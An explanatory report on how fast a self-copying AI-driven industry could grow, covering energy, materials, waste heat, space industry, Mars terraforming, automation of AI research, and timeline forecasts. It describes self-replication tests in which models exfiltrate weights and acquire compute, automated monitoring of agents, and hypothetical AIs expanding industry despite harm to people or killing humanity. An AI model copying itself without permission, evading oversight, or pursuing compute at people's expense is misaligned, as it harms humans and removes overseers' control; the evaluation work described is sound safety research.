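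The design depends on some unproven technology. Perovskite panels of this kind are not yet in large-scale production, and one of the battery's catalysts has worked for only a few hundred hours in tests but would have to last a year. Claude helped design the system and estimated how much material and time it would take to build each factory.

The calculation also covers only the power supply. Binder left out robots, vehicles and computer chips, which have longer supply chains. He thinks these could limit growth more than energy does. In his model of an economy that still burns fossil fuels, even free energy shortens the doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel then limit growth.

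### Learning by making more

Robots and chips might also become much easier to make. Manufacturing costs often fall by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubles, a pattern known as an experience curve. Forethought collected estimates of how many doublings it takes to halve costs.

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
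| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |

These figures are the basis for the guess that robots would multiply twice as fast after every one to five doublings. Those for agriculture, the whole economy and chips count doublings of research spending rather than production. In most industries, production and research grew together over decades, so we can't tell from the data what would happen if production grew a thousandfold in a few years and research couldn't keep up.

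Forethought used the curves to estimate how fast robots could be multiplying by the time they ran short of energy. Five percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth could power about 10<sup>14</sup> robots that each used as much energy as a human body. People have built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, so the number could grow a billionfold, which would take about 30 doublings. A doubling time that started at a year would fall to a few hours if it halved after every three doublings, but to less than a second if it halved after every one. This range is so wide that the curves are a poor guide to growth on this scale.

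Starting the count at 100,000 robots also overstates the room for learning. Robots can't multiply without mines, steel mills and power plants, which the world already has in large numbers. People use about 18 terawatts of energy, and 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth is about 10,000 terawatts, so industry as a whole has room for only about nine doublings. If its doubling time started at a year and halved after every three doublings, it would fall to about six and a half weeks. Forethought acknowledges that other equipment could slow the growth in robots if its cost fell more slowly than theirs.

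### Flies, rats and very small machines

Some animal populations can double in days or weeks. At 29°C, a fruit fly grows from egg to adult in a week, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so a population with plenty of food could double roughly every day. Rat populations take about six weeks to double. Forethought chose animals with brains for this comparison because a machine might need a brain to build anything complicated. It suggests that robot populations could eventually double in days or weeks too.

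Fruit flies show that no law of physics prevents something with a brain from copying itself within days. They are weaker evidence about industry, because a fly makes little of what it needs. It eats sugars and proteins that other organisms have made, much as a robot might assemble copies of itself from a supply of finished parts.

Algae are a fairer comparison because they live on sunlight, water, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals, and the fastest double every couple of hours. But algae don't smelt copper, hold up a roof or send electricity across a continent, and they make only more algae, while a self-copying industry has to make lorries, furnaces and chips. Tiny machines might multiply first and then build bigger ones on command, but nobody knows how to give such instructions to a living organism like a fly.

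The rate at which animals such as flies reproduce isn't an upper limit on how fast industry could copy itself either, because natural selection favours flies whose offspring survive rather than the fastest copying that physics allows.

The most speculative possibility is molecular manufacturing, the atom-by-atom nanotechnology in Yudkowsky's example. Small machines have more surface area for their weight, so they could take in material faster. Nobody has built a general-purpose machine of this kind, so its doubling time is unknown. Binder says it would still need to store electricity for the night and move it to where it was needed, which would probably keep the doubling time at weeks. If it could do everything locally, he can't rule out a doubling time of several days.

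### Minerals and land

The faster an industry grows, the sooner the size of the planet limits it. If Binder's solar power system started at 18 terawatts, it would cover all the land on Earth in under five months if it doubled every 16 days, or in a little over eight years if it doubled every year.

Several elements would become scarce before then. The table compares the material Binder's design needs with known reserves, which are the deposits that companies can mine profitably today.

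| Element | Power supply at which reserves would run out | Possible way round the shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 60 terawatts | Use a different perovskite |
| Iodine | 70 terawatts | Extract it from seawater |
| Tin | 480 terawatts | Mine poorer deposits or use another material |
| Nickel | 540 terawatts | Mine poorer deposits |
| Copper | 1,100 terawatts | Mine poorer deposits or use aluminium |

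Binder's own figures suggest that copper would run short before solar panels cover most of the land, which is when he expects a shortage. Known deposits, including the poorer ones, hold enough copper for about 1,700 terawatts, which would take 28 percent of the land. The table counts only the power supply, not the factories and robots that would use the electricity.

Forethought doubts that materials would stop growth, because people have always found new deposits, substitutes or ways to use less. But they usually had decades to do it. Reserves that would last 50 years at today's rate of use would last only about five if use doubled every year. An AI might be good at finding substitutes, but it would have to find them much faster than people ever have.

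Land is harder to replace. Binder's panels would deliver about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night at a sunny site. Supplying today's 18 terawatts would take 450,000 square kilometres of panels, about the area of Sweden. After six doublings, the panels would cover an area almost as large as Africa.

### Waste heat

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) estimates that this heat now averages about 0.04 watts per square metre over the whole planet. The greenhouse gases people have added to the air trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, so waste heat adds little to global warming so far.

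Waste heat would matter after a few doublings. If energy use doubled six times from 18 terawatts, it would reach about 1,150 terawatts, or 2.3 watts per square metre of Earth's surface. Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, so industry would add almost 1 percent to the planet's heat supply. Even if industry emitted no greenhouse gases, its effect on the climate would be similar to that of the greenhouse gases humans have added so far. If energy use kept doubling every year, much larger changes would follow within a few years.

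| Doublings from today | Energy use | Waste heat per square metre | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,150 terawatts | 2.3 watts | 0.7°C |
| 9 | 9,200 terawatts | 18 watts | 5°C |
| 12 | 74,000 terawatts | 145 watts | 36°C |

The last column applies Balbi and Lingam's formula, which balances the heat reaching the surface against the heat escaping to space. The formula leaves out feedbacks such as extra water vapour, so the real warming would probably be greater, though the oceans would take decades to warm. Rapid warming of about 6°C might cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity. At around 42°C, give or take ten degrees, Earth could begin to lose its water to space.

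Balbi and Lingam calculate that a civilisation growing by even 1 percent a year would heat its planet enough to make it uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of industrialising. An industry that doubled every year could reach that point about 12 years from now. The heat would threaten living things long before it stopped the machines, since computers and steel mills can work in places too hot for forests or people. An AI that cared only about computing power might therefore keep expanding its industry despite the heat.

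Solar power adds less heat than nuclear power because most of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. Suppose 100 units of sunlight fall on pale ground that reflects 30 of them. A black panel in the same place absorbs all 100 and turns 25 into electricity, which becomes heat when somebody uses it. The planet gains 30 units of heat from the sunlight that the ground would have reflected. A nuclear plant that made the same 25 units of electricity would add about 75 units of new heat.

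Solar power's advantage depends on the ground and the panel. On dark soil that reflects only 10 units of light, the panel would add 10 units of heat. Balbi and Lingam estimate that solar power might add heat equal to as little as 30 percent of the energy it supplies, but they assume panels that turn all the light they absorb into electricity. In the pale-ground example, the extra heat is 120 percent of the electricity. Solar power would therefore postpone the heat problem by a few doublings at most.

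### How much room is left for AI to improve?

These limits on energy also limit chips. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates how much each of the three feedback loops could increase effective compute if there were no regulation or other human obstacles.

| Source of improvement | Possible increase in effective compute |
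|---|---|
| Software | About 10<sup>13</sup> times |
| Chip technology | About 200 times with present kinds of chip, and 10<sup>6</sup> times in total |
| Chip production on Earth | About 10<sup>5</sup> times |
| Chip production in space | A further 10<sup>9</sup> times |

Together, the three loops could raise effective compute about 10<sup>24</sup>-fold on Earth and 10<sup>33</sup>-fold with all the Sun's energy. The software figure is the largest and the least certain. A person learns everything they know with roughly 10<sup>24</sup> brain operations. Davidson and colleagues compared this with a hypothetical AI trained with 10<sup>29</sup> operations. If an AI operation were as useful as a brain operation, better software could make training at least 100,000 times more efficient.

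They then argued that an AI could learn much more efficiently than a brain, because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution was never a search for the best possible design. They estimated this further gain at between 10<sup>4</sup> and 10<sup>12</sup>, so the total could be from 10<sup>9</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>.

The chip technology figure has a firmer basis. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat. A computer can therefore erase no more than about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits per joule. At ten erasures per operation, that allows 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per joule, about three million times as many as today's chips perform. Engineers don't yet know how to build chips that come close to this limit. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle exceed this limit.

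Davidson and colleagues estimated that energy limits on Earth leave room for chip production to grow about 300,000-fold. AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity, so their share could rise about 100-fold, and the estimate multiplies this by 3,000 on the assumption that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as people use now. That solar figure looks too high for any plausible solar technology. To supply that much, Binder's panels would have to cover more than two and a half times Earth's surface. If they covered all the land, they would supply about 330 times present energy use, and the room for more chips would fall to about 33,000-fold.

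That is still 15 doublings. But if these estimates are even roughly right, software has far more room to improve than chip production has to grow, so factories on Earth would probably contribute less to an AI's final capability than better programs would. The factories could matter a great deal, though, by supplying the chips on which the AI developed and ran those programs.

### Industry in space

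Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. To use much more of it, an AI would have to put solar collectors in orbit around the Sun, an arrangement often called a Dyson sphere. The billionfold increase that Davidson and colleagues allow for would take another 30 doublings. Industry in space that doubled every year could achieve this in three decades if it found enough material and made nearly everything it needed. As with NASA's lunar factory, even a small share of imported parts would soon add up to an enormous cargo.

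An AI that kept Earth habitable would have to leave most of this energy in space, because beaming it down would heat the planet, so the chips would have to be in space too. Cooling them would be harder there than on Earth, because a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, expect gigawatt-scale orbiting data centres to need radiators of several square kilometres. By the standard formula for thermal radiation, a flat radiator at 27°C would need about one square kilometre per gigawatt. The solar panels for the same data centre would be roughly three times as large as that radiator, so cooling would add to the cost but would not make the project impossible.

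Light takes about 17 minutes to cross Earth's orbit, so chips on opposite sides of the Sun couldn't work closely together on one training run. They could instead run separate copies of the AI that exchanged results from time to time.

Beyond the solar system, distance would also end exponential growth. The material reached by an industry spreading in every direction at a constant speed would grow with the cube of time. If it reached 1,000 stars in a certain time, it would reach 8,000 in twice that time, however quickly its factories could copy themselves.

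### Warming Mars

An AI with factories in space could also terraform a planet, making it more like Earth. Mars is too cold for liquid water to last on most of its surface, and its air pressure is less than 1 percent of Earth's. *Feasibility of keeping Mars warm with nanoparticles* (Ansari, Kite and colleagues, 2024) proposes warming the planet with metal rods about nine thousandths of a millimetre long. The rods would let sunlight through but block much of the heat escaping from the ground. In the paper's climate models, releasing 30 litres of rods a second warmed Mars by about 30°C, enough to melt some ice in summer.

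The project would be large but within the range of existing industry. Each year, machines would have to dig up about 40 million tonnes of Martian soil and extract roughly 2 million tonnes of aluminium, equal to a thousandth of the metal people produce on Earth. A factory like NASA's 100-tonne seed would need about 14 doublings to reach that output, assuming it worked on Mars, could double every year and made its own weight in rods annually.

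The proposal assumes that each rod stays in the air for ten years, which Ansari and colleagues call a major uncertainty. If the rods fell after 100 days, the factories would have to make almost 37 times as many. In *3D Global Climate Simulations of Synthetic Mars Warming*, Landefeld and Lesch (2026) simulated what would happen without replacements. They swapped Mars's natural dust for a single dose of aluminium particles and added a large ice sheet in a deep basin. Over a Martian year, the surface averaged about 3°C colder than in a simulation with the same ice sheet and natural dust. This suggests that the factories could never stop making rods, though the simulation didn't test a continuous supply.

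Making the air breathable would be a far bigger job. Turyshev (2026), in *Terraforming Mars*, worked out what each stage would need.

| Goal | Material needed | Industry needed |
|---|---|---|
| Enough air pressure to go without a pressure suit | 2.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> kilograms of gas | 7,700 tonnes a second for 1,000 years |
| Enough oxygen to breathe | 8.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> kilograms of oxygen | At least 380 terawatts for 1,000 years |

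People would still need breathing equipment after the first stage. The accessible carbon dioxide on Mars would supply only about a third of the pressure needed, and breathable air would also need a gas such as nitrogen to reduce the risk of fire. Turyshev found no credible way to reach either goal without centuries of planetary-scale industrial work.

Self-copying factories could shorten the build-up. Starting from one megawatt, a power supply that doubled every year would pass 380 terawatts in 29 years. But sunlight would then limit the rate. If panels as efficient as Binder's covered all of Mars, they would supply about 4,200 terawatts under clear skies. Even with no energy wasted, they would need about 90 years to split enough water to make the oxygen. To finish sooner, the AI would need nuclear power or giant mirrors in orbit.

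Robots don't breathe, so an AI would probably make Mars habitable only if people asked it to. For its own purposes, it might prefer to leave Mars cold and cover the ground with solar panels and data centres, although each square metre of panel would get less than half as much sunlight as it would near Earth.

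## How much of the loop runs without people today?

People still take part in every step of the loop that a terraforming AI would have to close, but they do far less in some steps than in others. At the leading AI developers, AI now writes most of the code and does a growing share of the research. Chip factories have run largely by themselves for years, but people build them and repair their machines. Robots that can do varied physical work are only starting to appear in factories.

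### AI research

Anthropic measures how much of its own AI research and development Claude does, using a scale from Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, and the top three levels matter most here:

- **AL3:** AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- **AL4:** AI "leads". It completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.
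- **AL5:** AI notices a problem, works out what to do about it, then builds, tests and deploys the solution with no person involved.

In August 2026, Claude led 26 percent of the work Anthropic measured, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts Claude's share at 1 percent in March, so nearly all of the increase came within about five months.

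A person must still choose and supervise the tasks that Claude "leads." Anthropic rated the work from Slack messages and other internal records, so the index depends partly on what employees wrote down.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had run for less total time than the staff had worked. This ratio measures running time rather than results, so eight hours an agent spends on a dead end count as much as eight hours spent fixing a serious bug.

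The intern usually needs help with longer jobs. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded, and left out those whose outcome was unclear. Agents did help researchers work out why an experiment wouldn't run, a job that used to take up colleagues' time. Attendance fell at the regular help sessions several teams held for such problems, and one team stopped holding them.

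#### Writing code and reproducing research

The figures for code are higher. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to a company filing described in Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Each engineer was adding more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. But research has not become 45 times faster, because people still have to check the code and decide what to do with it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that human code review had become the constraint.

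This is Jones and Tonetti's weak-link problem within a single company. Suppose the work that Claude now leads used to take 26 percent of a research project's time. If Claude did that work instantly and nothing else changed, the project would go only 35 percent faster. To double the pace, AI would also have to speed up the work that people still direct closely.

AI has become good at repeating research that people have already done. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later the benchmark was too easy to be useful.

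Anthropic calls this a prerequisite for original research. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model can choose a worthwhile question or devise its own method, because the published paper supplies both.

### Has AI made AI research faster?

In August 2026, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. The company was less certain in a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below a twofold speedup, and that it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the company's own indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

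METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying test scores for unreleased models, data on computing and staff, and interviews with about 15 employees. It concluded that by October the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the speed-up was 1.9-fold (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

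*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that researchers attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI, though they called this estimate very uncertain. They were confident that training computation had not simply started growing faster. Lorica adds that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

The doubling is less certain than the confidence interval suggests. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4-fold when other companies' models are included. The benchmarks mostly have answers that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate progress on messier work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

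Outsiders can't settle these questions from the published evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Even METR's staff, who had seen that evidence, were unsure how to interpret much of it.

Employees reported much larger gains. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast. Both figures could still be right, because if a little over half of the research process became 12 times faster and the rest stayed the same, the overall speed would double.

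On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this decision on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what current models had done. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed it. The evidence therefore supports a recent speed-up of very roughly a factor of two, but not yet a doubled pace sustained for years.

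A doubled pace also does not mean that the loop can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues judged in September that it could not yet do so. Anthropic is still adding people as well as better AI, and its headcount rose more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. To test the loop properly, a developer would have to stop adding people and chips and see whether progress still accelerated.

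#### What is left for people

Most of the acceleration at Anthropic comes from AI assisting human researchers. METR's view, as summarised by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that AI could not yet build its own successor but might soon be able to.

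People still make most of the decisions about what to work on. They set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to train a larger model or release one. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up a very small share.

People also decide when to stop. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, after disclosing a delay in an October filing. At the end of November, it also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can check either measure. Even an enforced restriction may not slow research much. After OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August, the number of chips assigned to training experiments with models of that class fell by 59 percent in a week. But its researchers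 moved other experiments onto most of the freed chips, so total use in the training work OpenAI analysed hardly changed.

Supervision is becoming automated too. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Software checked every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person, according to Mint. People still set the rules, but they review only a tiny part of the agents' work.

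### Chip design

For decades, engineers have used software to lay out chips because nobody could place billions of transistors by hand. Newer AI systems now make some of the decisions that engineers used to make when using that software.

The best-known example is Google's method for floorplanning, which means deciding where the large blocks of a chip should go. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., 2021) reported that the method could produce a layout in under six hours that was as good as or better than one made by human designers. Google used the method in several generations of its AI chips.

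Independent researchers disputed how good Google's method was. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt it and found that older optimisation methods generally did better. Google's researchers replied that the rebuilt version had skipped the training on earlier chips that the method relies on, and had used far less computing power. The dispute is about whether AI beats other software at this task, and neither side claims that it designs a whole chip.

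AlphaEvolve, a later Google system, uses language models to propose and test changes to code. In 2025, Google reported that AlphaEvolve had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit and that a future AI chip would include the change. Google acknowledged in its paper that its ordinary design software had independently found the same improvement. AlphaEvolve also made one part of the software for training Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster, which cut their total training time by about 1 percent. An AI thus helped make its own successor cheaper to train, completing the software loop on a small scale.

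People still decide what a chip is for, choose its overall architecture and are responsible for checking that it works. Correcting an error in a finished chip can mean waiting months for another batch, whereas a software error takes minutes to fix.

### Chip factories and data centres

In the leading-edge fabs that the Samsung engineer described, people do only maintenance and repairs. Vehicles on overhead rails carry sealed boxes of wafers between machines, and software decides where each box goes next. Technicians clean the machines, replace worn parts and work out why a batch failed.

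A fab's level of automation in daily operation is a poor guide to how much labour it takes to build the next one. Even if a fab needed nobody to move its wafers, construction crews would still have to put up the next building, and specialists would still have to spend months installing and adjusting each of the most complex machines.

People and software divide the work similarly in data centres. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes 54 days of training on 16,384 AI chips. The run had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, and hardware faults caused roughly three-quarters of them. Only three interruptions required significant manual work; software detected the rest and restarted the job.

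Restarting a job doesn't repair the hardware, however. The software can avoid a failed chip, but a technician has to go to the rack to replace it. About 59 percent of the interruptions came from problems with the AI chips or their memory. At that rate, there would be about 1,700 such problems a year, or about one for every ten chips, though not every problem ruins a chip. Without technicians, training could continue for a good while on a slowly shrinking set of machines.

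### Robots

The world had about 4.66 million industrial robots in operation in 2024, according to *World Robotics 2025*, the yearly survey by the International Federation of Robotics. Factories installed 542,000 that year, and the number in operation grew by 9 percent. At that pace it doubles every eight years, far slower than the yearly doubling in Binder's automated economy.

Most of these machines are arms that weld, lift or paint in a fixed place. They are stronger and more precise than people, but Binder points out that engineers had to program each movement in advance, at great expense, because the machines could not see or think. A factory that adds another arm still needs an engineer to program it and a technician to repair it.

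Robots that can adapt to their surroundings are much rarer. Denain and Rivière give a figure of about 16,000 humanoids for 2025, about 3 percent of the number of industrial robots installed in 2024. According to Binder, the Chinese manufacturer Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, so the price of the hardware is not what keeps humanoids out of most jobs.

Robots' performance in demonstrations has improved quickly. Binder describes systems that fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, after training on recordings of people operating robots remotely. Language models can now direct robot arms and fly drones. But a demonstration can be repeated until it works, and viewers learn little from it about how often the robot fails or who fixes the problem.

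#### Eleven months in a car plant

*F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* (2025), by the American company Figure, is one of the more detailed public records of humanoid robots in real production. It describes an 11-month deployment at BMW's plant in South Carolina, where the robots picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them in a fixture for welding. They ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts. Figure aimed to place over 99 percent of parts correctly in each shift, with no human intervention.

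This was sustained work on a real production line, which is much stronger evidence than a video. But it was one task, and Figure reported its own results. Even if a single robot did all the work, it ran for only about 16 percent of the hours in the 11 months, while the economic calculations are based on robots working day and night. The forearm failed most often, and people repaired it.

#### Robots that build robots

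FANUC, a Japanese manufacturer, has for decades used its own robots to help make more robots. The magazine article *Fade to Black* (Null and Caulfield, 2003) reported that one of its factories made about 50 robots every 24 hours and could run unsupervised for as long as 30 days.

In terms of closure, FANUC's factory in 2003 had automated much of one step and relied on the world economy for the rest. Other companies supplied its materials and components, people had built the building, and customers needed engineers to install the robots they bought. The factory also made robots at a steady rate. To multiply, its robots would have had to build more factories, which would have needed more suppliers.

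### Copying the software

Software is the one part of the loop that machines can copy almost perfectly. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested whether AI models could copy themselves without permission. Its *RepliBench* (2025), by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divided the job into skills such as obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's files out of a secured system, and keeping the copy running. It tested five models on 86 tasks in 20 groups.

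The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. When the researchers counted only the hardest version of each task, the number fell to nine. Models could rent computers from a cloud provider and write programs that spread themselves, but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

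Newer models did better. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said that two leading models succeeded in more than 60 percent of its self-replication tests. It still thought a real attempt would be unlikely to succeed, and it had not seen a model spontaneously try to copy itself. These controlled tests covered separate skills, so they don't measure how likely an AI would be to complete the whole process while people tried to stop it.

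Even a perfect score would not mean that an AI could reproduce the machines it runs on. Copying a one-terabyte model over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 13 minutes, while building a large data centre to run it on takes about two years. An AI that copies itself onto a rented server uses chips that people made, without adding to the world's supply. If those chips were already busy, the new copy has to displace another program.

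| Link | What machines do | What people still do | Best measure | Date | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Write most of the code, run experiments, complete many well-defined tasks | Set priorities, judge results, supervise, approve training and release | AI "leads" 26 percent of the work and does none of it fully autonomously | August 2026 | Anthropic, on its own work |
| Speed of AI research | Assist researchers, and account for perhaps 80 percent of the recent speed-up | Make the most important contributions to training | About 2 times the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 | October 2026 | METR, with access to Anthropic's data |
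| Chip design | Place blocks and suggest changes to circuits | Choose the architecture and take responsibility for checking the design | Layouts in under six hours, though researchers dispute their quality | 2021 to 2023 | Google; Cheng and colleagues |
| Chip factories | Move and process wafers | Build the fab, install and repair machines, diagnose faults | No overall measurement; automatic except for maintenance and repairs | Undated | A Samsung engineer's account |
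| Data centres | Detect faults and restart jobs | Build the site and replace broken parts | 3 of 419 unexpected interruptions needed significant manual work | 2024 | Meta |
| Industrial robots | Repeat programmed movements | Program, install and repair them | 4.66 million in operation, growing 9 percent a year | 2024 | International Federation of Robotics |
| Humanoid robots | A few factory tasks | Most varied physical work, and repairs to the robots | More than 90,000 parts loaded in 1,250 hours | 2025 | Figure |
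| Software copying | Many of the component skills, in controlled tests | Make, install and power the hardware | More than 60 percent success for two leading models | December 2025 | UK AI Security Institute |

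## When do forecasters expect it, and how fast?

In November 2026, one group of forecasters predicted that AI would probably be able to replace all the human researchers at a leading AI company during 2027. Few forecasters have said when machines could also replace the people who build power plants and chip factories.

A forecast can address when AI will be able to do AI research by itself, how fast it will improve after that, or how much longer machines will take to automate physical industry. A forecaster could be right about one and badly wrong about the others. AI might take over research in 2027 but improve no faster than before, because each discovery is harder than the last. Or it might become superintelligent within months, with the first robot-built chip factory still years away.

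### Three older models

Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) predicts how fast the economy would grow but gives no date. In his model, machines at first do only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage. This makes the remaining workers more productive, so wages rise. As computers get cheaper, machines take over most jobs, and the economy can expand its workforce by building more of them. Economic growth becomes at least ten times faster, while wages can fall as fast as computer prices. The economy produces its own computers, but the model doesn't represent mines, robots or chip factories separately, so it leaves out possible shortages of them.

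Cunningham and colleagues note that Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) is an early formal model of how quickly AI could take over cognitive tasks. Davidson estimated how much effective compute AI would need to do every cognitive task, then simulated how soon developers would have it. In the model, AI that can do more tasks speeds up research on software and chips and attracts more investment. He gave about even odds that AI would go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to all of them in under three years. The model covers better chips and more spending on them, but not robots.

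Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) adds investors who decide how much to spend on chips, AI research and ordinary capital, and who pay extra if they expand too quickly. With the model's standard settings, these investors spend far more on AI than real companies were spending, and economic growth rises well above modern rates before AI can do every task. GATE treats computing power as a substitute for labour in general and does not model the robots that physical work would require.

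Researchers have since tended to study software and industry separately. Binder's calculation, for example, covers hundreds of industries but assumes AI can already do the work. The newest software forecasts start from measurements of how much AI helps its own developers, and few such measurements existed in 2023.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027* covers both software and factories. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario in April 2025. In the scenario, AI automates programming in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. The United States and China then set up special economic zones where robots can build factories without the usual permits. Companies convert car plants, and production heads for a million robots a month by mid-2028. In one of the two endings, AI kills humanity around the start of the 2030s to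 make room for its own infrastructure, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*.

A million robots a month is 12 million a year, or 750 times the number of humanoids companies made in 2025. The scenario also counts vehicles and assembly-line machines as robots, so the real increase would be smaller. Even so, Denain and Rivière thought 5 to 10 million humanoids a year was plausible only by the end of 2030. A superintelligence might expand production faster than people would, but it would start with the same shortage of gears.

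The scenario in *AI 2027* was never the group's central forecast. Kokotajlo later said they already expected things to take longer when they published it. They have since changed their dates several times, mostly for a milestone they call the "automated coder". This is an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

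| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence | 2034 (the group's model) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace all human researchers at an AI company | Probably during 2027 (all the authors) |

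*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave several reasons for the change in April. METR measures AI by the length of the programming tasks it can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. Kokotajlo now thought that this length was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also lowered the task length an automated coder would need to handle from three years to one, because a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. At a doubling every four months, the second change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

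By August, the group preferred a different method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, started from how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's central guess was that it makes them twice as fast. He supposed that the gain, which is the speed multiple minus 1, doubles every five months and that an automated coder would make programming 20 times as fast. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

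The forecast date depends a good deal on the starting speedup. An earlier METR study found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. If the true speedup in August had been 1.2, the same calculation would give May 2029. If the gain doubled every three and a half months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggested, the original date would move up to November 2027.

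The August forecasts had wide ranges around their medians. Kokotajlo gave a 10 percent chance that the automated coder would arrive by January 2027 and a 90 percent chance that it would arrive by April 2030. Lifland gave a 90 percent chance that it would arrive by October 2070.

### The November forecast

METR's report on Anthropic changed these forecasts within days. METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed and that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the change. From these estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. This was very unlikely under their August model. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive of the three, had put the probability below 4 percent.

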